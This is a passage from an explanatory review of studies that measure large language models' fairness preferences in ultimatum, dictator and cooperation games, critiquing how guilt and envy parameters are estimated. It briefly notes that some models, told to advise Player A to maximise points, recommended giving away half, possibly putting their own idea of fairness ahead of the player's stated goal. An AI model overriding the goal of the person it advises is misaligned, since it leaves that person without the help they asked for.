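| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.32 |

*Averages over all conditions, from Araujo and Uhlig. The last column applies the threshold formula to the average lowest acceptable share.*

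GPT-5 mini played close to the selfish benchmark in both roles. With a $10 pot and an AI responder, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent when it played for itself and about 20 percent when it advised a person, according to the researchers' regression estimates. Its average combines these two kinds of offer, which makes it seem the most human of the six models, since people usually offer 40 to 50 percent.

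DeepSeek came closer to human behaviour in one set of conditions. It offered a roughly even split at every stake when the responder was a person. When it advised a person playing against an AI, it offered about 10 percent of the pot. When it played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from about 54 percent of a $10 pot to about 6 percent of a $10,000 pot.

On average, DeepSeek offered 27 percentage points more to a person than to an AI, Llama 3.2 offered 13 more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral each offered 7 more. Gemma offered 24 points less to a person, and Llama 3.3's offers showed no clear difference. A guilt parameter estimated against one kind of opponent would therefore poorly predict play against the other.

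The size of the pot also affected most models' offers. Each tenfold increase lowered the average offer by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3, and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It raised Gemma's offers by 6 points and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged.

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, multiplying the pot by ten multiplies the utility of every division by ten, so the preferred share stays the same. A proposer with fixed parameters would change the share only if they expected responders to behave differently at higher stakes. That expectation would be reasonable with human responders, who rejected low offers less often as the stakes rose in Andersen and colleagues' experiment. But of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced its offers as the stakes rose.

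### Why offers above half do not fit

Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered more than half on average, and so did Llama 3.3 when it played for itself against an AI. Araujo and Uhlig call this an altruistic mode. The Fehr-Schmidt model can't explain these offers with any non-negative envy parameter.

Suppose the proposer offers s out of 1, with s above half. The proposer now has less than the responder, so guilt no longer applies and the utility of an accepted offer is

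U = (1 − s) − α(2s − 1) = (1 + α) − (1 + 2α)·s

If α is zero or positive, the proposer's utility falls with every extra cent offered above half. Offering more than half doesn't reduce the risk of rejection either, because a Fehr-Schmidt responder already accepts half. An even split is therefore better for the proposer than a larger offer, whatever their β.

Offering more than half is attractive only if α is below −0.5, meaning the proposer values the other player's money more than their own even when behind. Such a proposer should give away the whole pot. A proposer with α at exactly −0.5 would be indifferent between all offers of half or more. Blanco and colleagues excluded two participants who offered more than half from this part of their analysis because no β could account for their offers.

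The models' answers as responders rule out this explanation too. A player with a negative α would accept any offer, but Mistral's minimum acceptable offer was almost half the pot and Llama 3.2's was more than a third. Mistral would need an α of about 7 as responder and −0.5 or less as proposer.

The models' written reasons suggest that generosity may not be the main motive. Many described rejection as the main danger and a large offer as the safest way to avoid it. One Mistral response advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. Araujo and Uhlig conclude in the abstract of their revised paper that these offers reflect acceptance risk. They also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer. If the reasons are accurate, these models misjudged what responders would accept, and their offers are weak evidence of concern for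 the other player.

### How much money the proposers gave up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the best available payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 percent and that an AI responder uses the model's own average threshold. A proposer whose offer falls below the threshold earns nothing.

When the models played for themselves against an AI, they gave up between 8 percent (GPT-5 mini) and 96 percent (Llama 3.3) of the best payoff. Against a person, the five models with a reported figure gave up between 60 and 97 percent.

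These losses came from offering too much in some cases and too little in others. Llama 3.3 lost money because it gave nearly all of it away. GPT-5 mini lost 60 percent against people, mainly because many of its offers were below the assumed threshold of 25 percent. When it advised a person playing against an AI, it lost 96 percent by this measure, although it offered only about 1 percent of the pot. Its own average threshold was also about 1 percent, so tiny differences between offer and threshold decided whether the proposer received almost everything or nothing.

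The measure also counts an even split with a person as a loss of one third, because the proposer keeps 50 percent instead of the 75 percent that the assumption allows. Real proposers don't know the responder's threshold, and an even split can be the most profitable offer, as it was in Blanco and colleagues' experiment.

Newer consumer products were less extreme. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Their average offers ranged from 30 to 47 percent, and they gave up 25 to 63 percent of the feasible payoff. They offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human, and the minimum they would accept was 11 to 26 points higher when they acted on behalf of a person.

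Gu suggests that training on human feedback has led the models to behave as if they were human. The offers alone can't show that the models share people's concern for others, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection could make offers in the same range.

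## Inequity aversion in ten open-weight models

A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half because they fear rejection. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) removed that risk and estimated guilt and envy from the offers of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They conclude that most of these models are more averse to inequality than people typically are.

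Most of the models gave close to half when they played the game themselves, which is more than people give on average. But the guilt estimates, which run from 0.17 to 3.7, are weak evidence of how strong the aversion is, because very different values of guilt and envy fit the same offers equally well. Some of the most generous models also recommended giving half when told the player wanted as many points as possible.

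### The dictator game and its control

Player A chooses a share p of the pot to offer Player B. If B accepts, B gets that share and A keeps the rest. If B rejects, B gets nothing and A keeps the whole pot. Rejection never hurts A, so a selfish A offers nothing. Even an envious B does best to accept, because rejecting leaves B further behind.

Cook and colleagues used a control they call the pie game. Player A divides the pot into two accounts, and B chooses which one to take. A selfish A makes the accounts equal because it expects B to take the larger one, and a fair-minded A also makes them equal. A model that answers far from 50 percent has probably misunderstood the game. An answer of 50 percent is less informative, since a model could give it to any question about dividing money.

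The researchers described the games from three perspectives:

- **First person:** the model divides the pot with the user and chooses how much to offer them.
- **Third person:** the prompt describes Players A and B and tells the model that it is Player A.
- **Adviser:** the prompt gives the same description and asks the model to help Player A choose. It adds that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points."

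They also varied the size of the pot and whether they asked for reasons, and collected 120 dictator offers from each model. The models were Mistral v0.3 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 (24 billion each), Microsoft's Phi 4 and its two reasoning versions (14 billion each), Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion), AllenAI's OLMo 2 (13 billion), and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (about 109 and 400 billion). Only some of the experiments included the two Llama models.

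### Offers by model and perspective

| Model | Adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |

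*Average dictator offers in percent of the pot when the prompt did not ask for reasons, calculated from the regressions of Cook and colleagues.*

Eight of the ten models gave between 44 and 54 percent as Player A in the third-person version. Gemma 3 gave nothing from any perspective. Maverick gave almost nothing from two perspectives and about 20 percent in the first person.

Cook and colleagues attribute the jumps in the Mistral Small and Scout rows to the perspective of the prompt. But the adviser prompt also differs from the others by stating a goal, which is to maximise Player A's points. Mistral Small 3.1 may simply be following that instruction when it recommends giving 1 percent. Its 44 percent in the third person came from a prompt with no stated goal.

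The first-person and third-person prompts are easier to compare because neither states a goal, though the recipient changes from the user to a stranger. The two Mistral Small models gave 28 and 22 percentage points more in the third person. Maverick gave less, and Scout hardly changed.

Asking for reasons significantly changed the offers of only two models, raising Mistral Small 3.1's by 6 points and lowering Maverick's by 4.

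The researchers also report that offers did not depend meaningfully on the size of the pot, which they take as a sign of consistent preferences. A Fehr-Schmidt player with fixed parameters would give the same share of any pot. However, the published coefficients give the change per dollar to only three decimal places. If a model's offer fell by 20 percentage points between a $10 pot and a $510 pot, its coefficient would still appear as −0.000. Polachek and colleagues found that three other models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1, changed the share they gave as dictators as the stakes rose, though not linearly.

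### Generosity or a habit of answering half?

The adviser prompt tests whether a model understands the game and follows the stated goal. The correct recommendation is to give away nothing. Gemma 3, the two Llama models and Mistral Small 3.1 recommended zero or very close to it. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommended giving away slightly more than half, and Mistral v0.3 recommended 44 percent.

Those recommendations are hard to interpret as guilt on Player A's behalf, because the prompt specified Player A's goal. The models may have ignored that goal, misread the rules or put their own idea of fairness ahead of the player's interests.

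The pie game results support the same conclusion. All eight models that played it averaged between 45 and 60 percent from every perspective, so none was far from the right answer. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game and about half in this one, which suggests that it responded to the change in the rules. As advisers, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 gave nearly the same answer whether or not the other player could take the larger share. OLMo 2 answered 53 percent in one game and 50 in the other, and Phi 4 answered 52 and 50.

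The models' explanations also show that they still considered the risk of rejection after the rules had removed it. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40 percent by pointing out that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That reasoning makes sense in the ultimatum game, but in this game Player A earns more if B rejects. Gemma 3 described a minimal offer as a bet that the other player would prefer something to nothing, which is also ultimatum reasoning. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the models drew on published research about such games, and that the study did not try to separate this knowledge from the models' preferences.

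### The fitted parameters

To estimate guilt and envy, the researchers combined the Fehr-Schmidt function with a random utility model. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, and with the pot set to 1, the value of an offer p is

v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0)

and the probability of choosing it is

P(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ exp(v(q)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the offers q that the player could make. The researchers allowed offers in steps of a tenth of the pot. The noise parameter λ is the inverse of Charness and Rabin's precision γ, so a larger λ means more random choices.

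In their published table, Cook and colleagues use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's notation, and report the natural logarithm of each parameter. Phi 4's printed α of 0.394, for example, means a guilt parameter of e^0.394, or 1.48.

| Model | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) | Guilt if envy is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
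| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

*Estimates from Cook and colleagues, converted from logarithms. The last column follows from the formulas and gives a guilt value that fits the same offers equally well.*

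Gemma 3 has no estimates because it always offered zero, which shows only that its guilt parameter is at most 0.5. Corazzini and colleagues reported 0.542 for the earlier Gemma-7B, but they derived it from ultimatum offers with the reversed formula, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The published guilt parameter is above 1 for every fitted model except Maverick. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values that high because they imply that a player would burn money just to reduce their lead over the other player. The models could not burn money in this game, since every dollar went to one player or the other.

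### Why the offers don't determine guilt

The high values come from the way the model treats noise. For offers below half, utility changes at a rate of 2β − 1 as the offer rises. For offers above half, it falls at a rate of 1 + 2α. The choice probabilities depend on utility divided by λ, so the offers can reveal only two quantities:

(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

One quantity describes how quickly offers become rarer below an even split, and a second describes how quickly they become rarer above it. These two quantities can't determine the three parameters λ, β and α, because if λ rises, β and α can rise with it without changing the predicted probability of any offer.

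Phi 4's published values are a guilt of 1.48, an envy of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31. A guilt of 0.75, an envy of 0.09 and a λ of 0.08 give the same predictions, and so do a guilt of 3.65, an envy of 6.91 and a λ of 1. The first alternative describes a person with fairly strong guilt and almost no envy, while the second describes someone who would throw away their own money to avoid being ahead. Collecting more dictator offers from a fixed pot could not distinguish these sets of values.

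With envy set to zero, guilt is below 1 for every model except OLMo 2, whose fitted offers are more often above half than below it. But a guilt of 0.9 would also fit OLMo 2's offers if its envy were about −0.3, meaning that it puts some positive weight on a richer partner's payoff. The published estimates cannot include negative envy because they use the logarithm of envy, which is undefined for negative numbers.

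The paper's standard errors are small for most models, but this does not show that the estimates separate guilt from noise. The errors come from repeatedly resampling the same kind of offers, which adds no information about how to tell the two apart, and the fitting program may have settled near the same point each time. Even so, Scout's standard error is large, and its 95 percent interval for guilt runs from roughly 0.5 to 14.

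Cook and colleagues also cite the low estimates of λ as evidence that the Fehr-Schmidt model explains the behaviour well. This argument fails for the same reason, since λ could be higher or lower without changing the fit. They later say that the function is flexible enough to rationalise almost any behaviour in this game.

Offers at two different prices of giving would make it possible to estimate β and λ separately. If the player had to give up c dollars for each dollar the other player received, the first quantity would become (β(1 + c) − c)/λ. Two values of c would then give two equations for β and λ, which is another reason to prefer a budget-set task.

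### What identifies envy

Player A ends up behind only after offering more than half, so envy can be estimated only from those offers. If a model makes few of them, the estimate depends on how rare they are. If it makes none, the fit keeps improving as (1 + 2α)/λ grows, so the data place no upper limit on envy.

Maverick has the highest published envy, at 3.30, but this estimate is misleading. The model mostly kept the whole pot or offered half. It rarely gave more than half, but the money this would have cost is enough to explain that. A guilt of 0.46 and an envy of zero would produce exactly the same predictions as the published values.

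### Two clusters and a single peak

Several models' offers fell into two groups, one near zero and one near an even split. A single Fehr-Schmidt player with noise cannot produce this pattern, because the player's utility has only one peak, either at zero or at an even split.

Suppose a model offers 0 percent in half of its answers and 50 percent in the other half. The best fit has a guilt of 0.5, which makes every offer from 0 to 50 percent equally good. The fitted player would choose 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent about two thirds of the time, although the model never did. The estimate would also look like moderate guilt, even though the model gave two distinct kinds of answer.

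If the prompt causes the two clusters, it makes sense to estimate guilt separately for each prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 would then have a guilt below 0.5 with the adviser prompt and above 0.5 with the third-person prompt. Pooling the prompts gives a value in between that isn't accurate for either prompt.

The paper does not say which perspectives went into the fit, but all three can't have counted equally. A maximum-likelihood fit of this kind reproduces the average offer in its data, up to rounding. The published estimates imply average offers of about 43 percent for Mistral Small 3.1 and 49 percent for both Mistral Small 3.2 and Scout, but the models' actual offers, averaged over the three perspectives, were about 23, 28 and 31 percent, respectively. Either the fit left out some of the less generous answers, or the published values are not the best fit.

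### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

For their human benchmark, Cook and colleagues cite the July 2022 version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis and give logarithms of −0.86 for guilt and −0.71 for envy, which correspond to 0.42 and 0.49. The meta-analysis reports means of 0.291 for guilt and 0.425 for envy. The logarithm of 0.425 is −0.86, so they seem to have used the envy mean for guilt, perhaps because of the swapped letters. The 0.49 matches neither mean in the July version or the December one.

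Correcting these figures makes the models look even less like people. Phi 4's published guilt estimate is 3.5 times the paper's benchmark but 5.1 times the actual human mean. No guilt estimate in the July meta-analysis is above 0.80, and the highest in Nunnari and Pozzi's December version is 0.97.

The bigger problem is that the models' parameters have no fixed scale, so the offers don't support the claim about how much the models' guilt differs from the human mean. They do show that guilt is above 0.5 in eight of the nine fitted models, because (2β − 1)/λ is positive whatever the noise. Those eight therefore have more guilt than the human mean, at least under the prompts used in the fit. For Maverick, the offers allow any guilt from 0 to almost 0.5, so it could be above or below the human mean.

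The claim about envy has no support, because zero envy fits all nine models equally well. The comparison also favours high envy values for the models, because the human mean includes many negative estimates, which the logarithmic table rules out for the models.

Nor does a guilt above 0.5 make a model extreme, since Fehr and Schmidt put 40 percent of people at 0.6.

Cook and colleagues say they find stronger inequality aversion than Ross and colleagues did, but the two sets of estimates are not comparable because Ross and colleagues used the reversed formula for guilt.

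Comparing the offers themselves avoids all these problems. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator experiments found that people give away about 28 percent on average. The models' average offer was higher than that in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and perspective in the table of offers. Five of the ten exceptions were adviser prompts.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight other models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator question and asked each one ten times, so that the result would not depend on a single wording. Here too, most models most often split the money evenly.

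When these models departed from an even split, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. A Fehr-Schmidt player with a positive envy parameter would do this only by mistake. Qwen2.5 7B was the main exception and more often kept the larger share.

The wording still mattered for some models. Gemini gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the amount was larger, while people tend to give a smaller share. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's own chatbot made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude stayed close to an even split across nearly all the changes.

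### Disguising the task

Cook and colleagues tried to change the offers in three ways, first by disguising the game as an everyday financial decision. In one version, someone has yen left over from a trip and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount or exchange them for their full value. In another, a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount or close it at the market price. In the other two, a landlord can lower a tenant's rent. The discount corresponds to p, and the owner always earns most by setting it to zero.

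| Model | Dictator game | Rent, two versions | Yen exchange, two versions | Currency trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51 to 54 | 22, 6 | 39, 15 | 6 |
| Phi 4 | 45 to 54 | 16, 6 | 53, 37 | 29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 to 44 | 23, 23 | 16, 31 | 11 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 to 47 | 26, 28 | 13, 24 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 13, 12 | 0, 0 | 0 |

*Average offer or discount in percent when the prompt did not ask for reasons, from the regressions of Cook and colleagues. The last column is for a position of $201,000, taking the logarithm in the regression to base 10.*

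The disguises usually lowered the offers, and the trading version lowered them most consistently. The two Llama 4 models gave nothing in the trading and yen versions. But Gemma 3 became more generous in the rent versions, and Phi 4 recommended selling yen to an acquaintance at about half their value. OLMo 2's average discount in the main yen version fell from 39 to 17 percent when the prompt asked for reasons.

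Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers suggest that the disguises work partly by making the models less likely to draw on what they know about dictator games. The researchers also expected offers to fall as the other party became more distant or anonymous, as people's offers do. The closest test compared a best friend with an acquaintance as the buyer of the yen, and found no significant difference for any model.

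The payoffs are the same in every version, but the decisions differ morally. A trader who owns a position has no obvious reason to give part of it to a bank, whereas two strangers with a windfall have equal claims to it. People also keep more when they have earned the money. A model that gives half of a windfall to a stranger and nothing to a bank could therefore have a stable idea of fairness that the Fehr-Schmidt function leaves out.

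The disguised prompts also change the model's role. In both published yen prompts, the user owns the money and asks the model for advice. In one of the rent prompts, the model has to predict what a landlord will do. Predicting someone else's generosity doesn't measure the model's own guilt or envy.

### Personas

For the second method, Cook and colleagues asked the models to answer as 60 characters from Nemotron-Personas, a collection of fictional profiles that NVIDIA designed to match the US population. Each profile combines details such as age, education, occupation and city with a short description of the person. They varied the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt, and collected about 25,000 answers per model.

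The choice of persona explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1 to 6 percent in the other six models. Gemma 3 had always given nothing without a persona, but usually gave something when assigned one, though often less than the other models.

The other models mostly kept their offers the same but changed their explanations. When answering as Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45 percent and cited professional values and a balance of risks and benefits.

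These results apply to prompts that describe a person's background without stating how much the person cares about strangers. GPT-3.5's choices in the budget-set task also barely changed with the described person's age, sex or education. Prompts that directly describe someone as selfish or fair have had much larger effects, both in Horton's games and in those of Mei and colleagues.

### Control vectors

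The third method changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" versus "a fair and equitable agent". They used the differences between the two prompts' activations to get a control vector, a direction that runs from fairness towards self-interest.

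The researchers multiplied this vector by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations while the model answered a new question. A positive coefficient pushes the model towards self-interest and a negative one towards fairness. The researchers collected about 100 answers at each setting.

All the pairs used the currency-trading version of the game, but the vector also worked in the ordinary dictator game, where positive coefficients moved offers towards zero and negative ones moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share at extreme settings. In the trading game, the shifts were mostly slight, perhaps because that prompt already pushes the models strongly towards zero.

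The vector's transfer from one game to the other suggests that it captures something more general than how to price a currency trade. It may work much like an instruction to be rational or fair, since the researchers used those words to build it. They chart the offers but do not re-estimate guilt or envy after steering, so the size of the effect on either parameter is unknown. Steering was less reliable in the paper's other experiment, a job-search problem in which the models decided whether to accept a wage or wait for a better one.

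## Do the fitted weights predict play in other games?

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts tested whether fitted weights predict choices outside the data they came from. They fitted the same utility function to each of three open-weight models twice, once from a battery of standard preference tests and once from three cooperation games.

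In the battery, all three models weighted the other player's payoff about as much as their own (w near 0.5), but in every game w was close to zero. The battery therefore predicts these models' play poorly, although a fit from one game predicts choices in the others fairly well. People's fitted parameters also predict play in other games imperfectly, but several studies have found some predictive power.

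### One utility function for tests and games

The utility function has separate weights for money, inequality and the environment:

U = m·[(1 − w)·x + w·y] − q·|x − y| + e·E

Here x and y are the two players' payoffs and E is an environmental outcome, such as the change in a shared resource. The player puts weight m on money, q on the gap between the payoffs and e on the environment, with m + |q| + e = 1. The player dislikes a gap if q is positive and wants one if q is negative. As before, w is the weight on the other player's payoff, here as a share of the weight on money.

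If the environmental outcome is the same for every option, this is the Charness-Rabin function with

ρ = w + q/m and σ = w − q/m

Because Abels and colleagues restrict w to between 0 and 1, ρ and σ can't add up to less than zero. In Fehr-Schmidt terms, guilt must be at least as large as envy. That rules out many people, since envy was at least as large as guilt for 38 of the 61 participants in Blanco and colleagues' experiment. The restriction also makes a mildly spiteful player, who would need a negative w, look selfish.

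The researchers estimated decision errors together with these weights. For the games, they allowed for five kinds:

- **Imprecision:** the player usually picks better options but sometimes picks worse ones, as in the logit model with precision γ.
- **Discounting:** later rounds count for less than the current one.
- **Short-sightedness:** in some decisions the player ignores later rounds completely.
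- **Repetition:** the player tends to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it.
- **Lapses:** the player occasionally picks an action at random.

A low contribution could come from a low w or from a failure to think ahead. Fitting everything together can show which explanation the data better support, though the researchers caution that it can't guarantee a unique answer. It helps that the total payoff here changes from one option to the next, because guilt and noise were impossible to separate in the fixed-pot dictator game that Cook and colleagues used.

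### The battery and the three games

The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. The battery contains 220 choices across fifteen tests, ten of them published and five new. Of these choices, 165 involve only dividing money between the model and a passive recipient. They include 58 budget-set choices, 39 choices between two allocations from an experiment by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, and Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test. The other 55 involve an environmental cause, for example keeping tokens or using them to retire European emission permits.

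In the games, the model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Both receive 10 tokens each round and choose a number from 0 to 10.

- **Public goods game:** each token contributed returns between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the contributor and an amount in the same range to the partner.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** the players must together contribute 5, 10 or 15 tokens. If they fall short, they may lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round.
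- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** the players choose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock. Heavy harvesting lowers the return on effort and can make the stock collapse.

Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios per game, varying the number of rounds, the returns, the players' starting wealth and the environmental stakes. Each model played 100 of these ten times and the other 400 once. The prompt included the partner's rule, such as always contributing the same amount or copying the model's last move.

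A w of 0.5 and a w of zero predict opposite play in the public goods game. If a contributed token returns 0.75 to each player, the contributor loses 0.25 and the partner gains 0.75, so in a final round a player contributes if w is at least 0.25. Across the range of returns, this cut-off varies from 0.025 to 0.475 when both players' earnings count at the same rate and nothing else is at stake. In every such scenario, a player with a w of 0.5 would contribute all ten tokens and a player with a w of zero would contribute none.

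Selfishness is harder to detect in the other two games. In the collective-risk dilemma, with a 90 percent chance of losing everything, a selfish player would contribute up to 9 tokens to prevent the loss. In the common-pool game, suppose effort stops being profitable once the two players' total reaches 12, and the partner puts in 4. A selfish player who ignores the future would also put in 4, because more effort would reduce their own payoff, while a player who values both payoffs equally would put in 2.

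### Equal weights in the battery, selfish weights in the games

Without a persona, all three models had a w of about 0.5 in the battery, meaning they preferred whichever option had the larger combined payoff, no matter who received it. In the games, w was close to zero for every model, so nearly all the weight on money went to the model's own payoff.

The battery also produced high environmental weights for all three models. These weights fell substantially in the games, to nearly zero in the common-pool game for every model and in the public goods game for Muse and Qwen. Gemma's weight in the public goods game was somewhat larger.

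The gap weight q was near zero in both settings, which is compatible with the strong inequality aversion that Cook and colleagues reported. When the pot is fixed and w is 0.5, every division has the same combined value, so even a tiny dislike of gaps makes an even split the best choice. When the total varies, the same player will accept a large gap for a slightly larger total.

The researchers used each model's battery weights to predict its choices in the final round of each game, where poor planning can't explain an error because no later rounds remain. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than the battery fit predicted. The error was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. The fit predicted fairly balanced payoffs, but both models kept high payoffs for themselves and left their partners with little. Gemma's error in that game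 was in the same direction but smaller. Environmental outcomes were also often worse than predicted, though less consistently.

Partners did better in the other two games, even though w was near zero there as well. A selfish player may prevent a collective loss or limit harvesting to protect their own earnings. Researchers who counted cooperative actions in those games could mistake this self-interest for concern about the partner.

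### Giving the models explicit priorities

Abels and colleagues repeated the battery and the games with 24 persona prompts. Each prompt described a different mix of priorities, such as caring equally about both people's material well-being or wanting larger differences between them. The researchers then compared the fitted weights with the priorities in each prompt.

| Priority in the prompt | Target | Mean in the games | Mean in the battery |
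|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, not the other's | w = 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Other's payoff, not own | w = 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The smallest gap | q = 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The largest gap | q = −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| A larger gap, with half the weight | q = −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money only | m = 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| The environment only | e = 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| No concern for the environment | e = 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

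*Persona targets and fitted weights from Abels and colleagues. The game figure for the environment-only persona is the average of the three games.*

In both settings, the fitted weights closely matched instructions about whose payoff to favour, or about making the payoff gap as small or as large as possible. They did not always match other extreme instructions. The money-only personas had a money weight of just 0.63 in the battery, and the environment-only persona had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

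The same method recovered a w of 0.93 from game choices when the prompt put the other player first, so it can detect generosity in these games. The default w near zero, estimated without personas, is therefore unlikely to result from a failure of the method.

Personas matched intermediate targets less precisely. Those with target money weights of one third and one half had almost the same average weight in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. Across all personas, environmental weights averaged above target in the collective-risk dilemma and below target in the common-pool game. A user who asks an agent to balance several goals may therefore get a different balance in different situations.

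Strong correlations across personas also did not guarantee accurate estimates of w. For Gemma and Qwen, the battery's estimates correlated strongly with the game estimates across personas, so the battery could distinguish a generous persona from a selfish one. But it still gave the wrong w for the same models without a persona.

### From one game to another

To test transfer, the researchers used all the parameters fitted to one game, including the decision errors, to predict choices in another game without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who had the priorities described in the persona prompt and almost never made a mistake.

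Weights fitted in one game and applied to another predicted the chosen action at least as accurately in most cases. They did slightly worse for Qwen when transferred to the common-pool game, and for Muse when transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Weights fitted in the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, possibly because that game combines a personal cost of contributing, as in the public goods game, with a collective loss to avoid, as in the common-pool game.

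This is encouraging, but the comparison was easy in some respects. The ideal player puts almost all its probability on one action, so it scores very badly on some measures whenever a model chooses another. The results also average over 23 personas with sharply different goals, and each persona prompt was the same in both games. A fit could predict the second game well mostly because it had captured the persona's instructions in the first. The transfer results are therefore weaker evidence about the models' default preferences than the finding that w was near zero in all three games.

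### Why the battery and the games disagree

The models may have recognised the published tests and given answers they had learned to associate with them. Abels and colleagues did not test this. Recognition could also affect the games, because the public goods game is just as well known, although the prompts described it as a community contribution and varied the payoffs.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, asked twelve smaller models to name five kinds of experiment from the instructions. Their ability to name the experiments did not predict their behaviour. This weakens recognition as an explanation but does not rule it out, because a model may reproduce a familiar answer without being able to name the experiment.

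The environmental weights may differ because the battery and the games measure different things. In the battery, tokens go to a charity or retire emission permits, while in the games the environmental outcome is a number in experimental units that never affects anyone's earnings. The battery may also prompt concern by asking about the environment so directly, which would fit its average environmental weight of 0.21 for personas told to ignore the environment. But this doesn't easily explain the fall in w, which measures only how the weight on money is divided between the two players.

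The partner is a more plausible cause of that fall. The recipient in the battery is passive, while the partner in the games follows a rule stated in the prompt. A model might care less about a partner that behaves like a program. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment, for example, several models offered much less to an AI than to a person. Some of the scripted partners also contribute nothing or punish the model, and people care less about uncooperative partners. The utility function has no term for reciprocity, so a reaction to such partners may appear as a low w.

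Repeated play may also matter, even though the final-round test rules out planning errors as the only cause. By the final round of a longer game, a model has already received several rounds of results and may choose as if the task were to maximise its score. The battery presents isolated choices with no running total. Comparing only the single-round scenarios with the battery would show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

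The amount of reasoning may also have differed. The researchers set a low reasoning effort for the battery but do not give a setting for the games. A difference could have a large effect, because in Bin Tareaf's experiments, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. GPT-3.5's behaviour in the budget-set task changed completely when the prompt stated the same prices differently, so a different wording might narrow or widen the difference here.

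### How well people's parameters carry over

The study has no human participants, so it can't show whether people's weights would also be lower in these games than in this battery. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the same people took a preference test and played other games.

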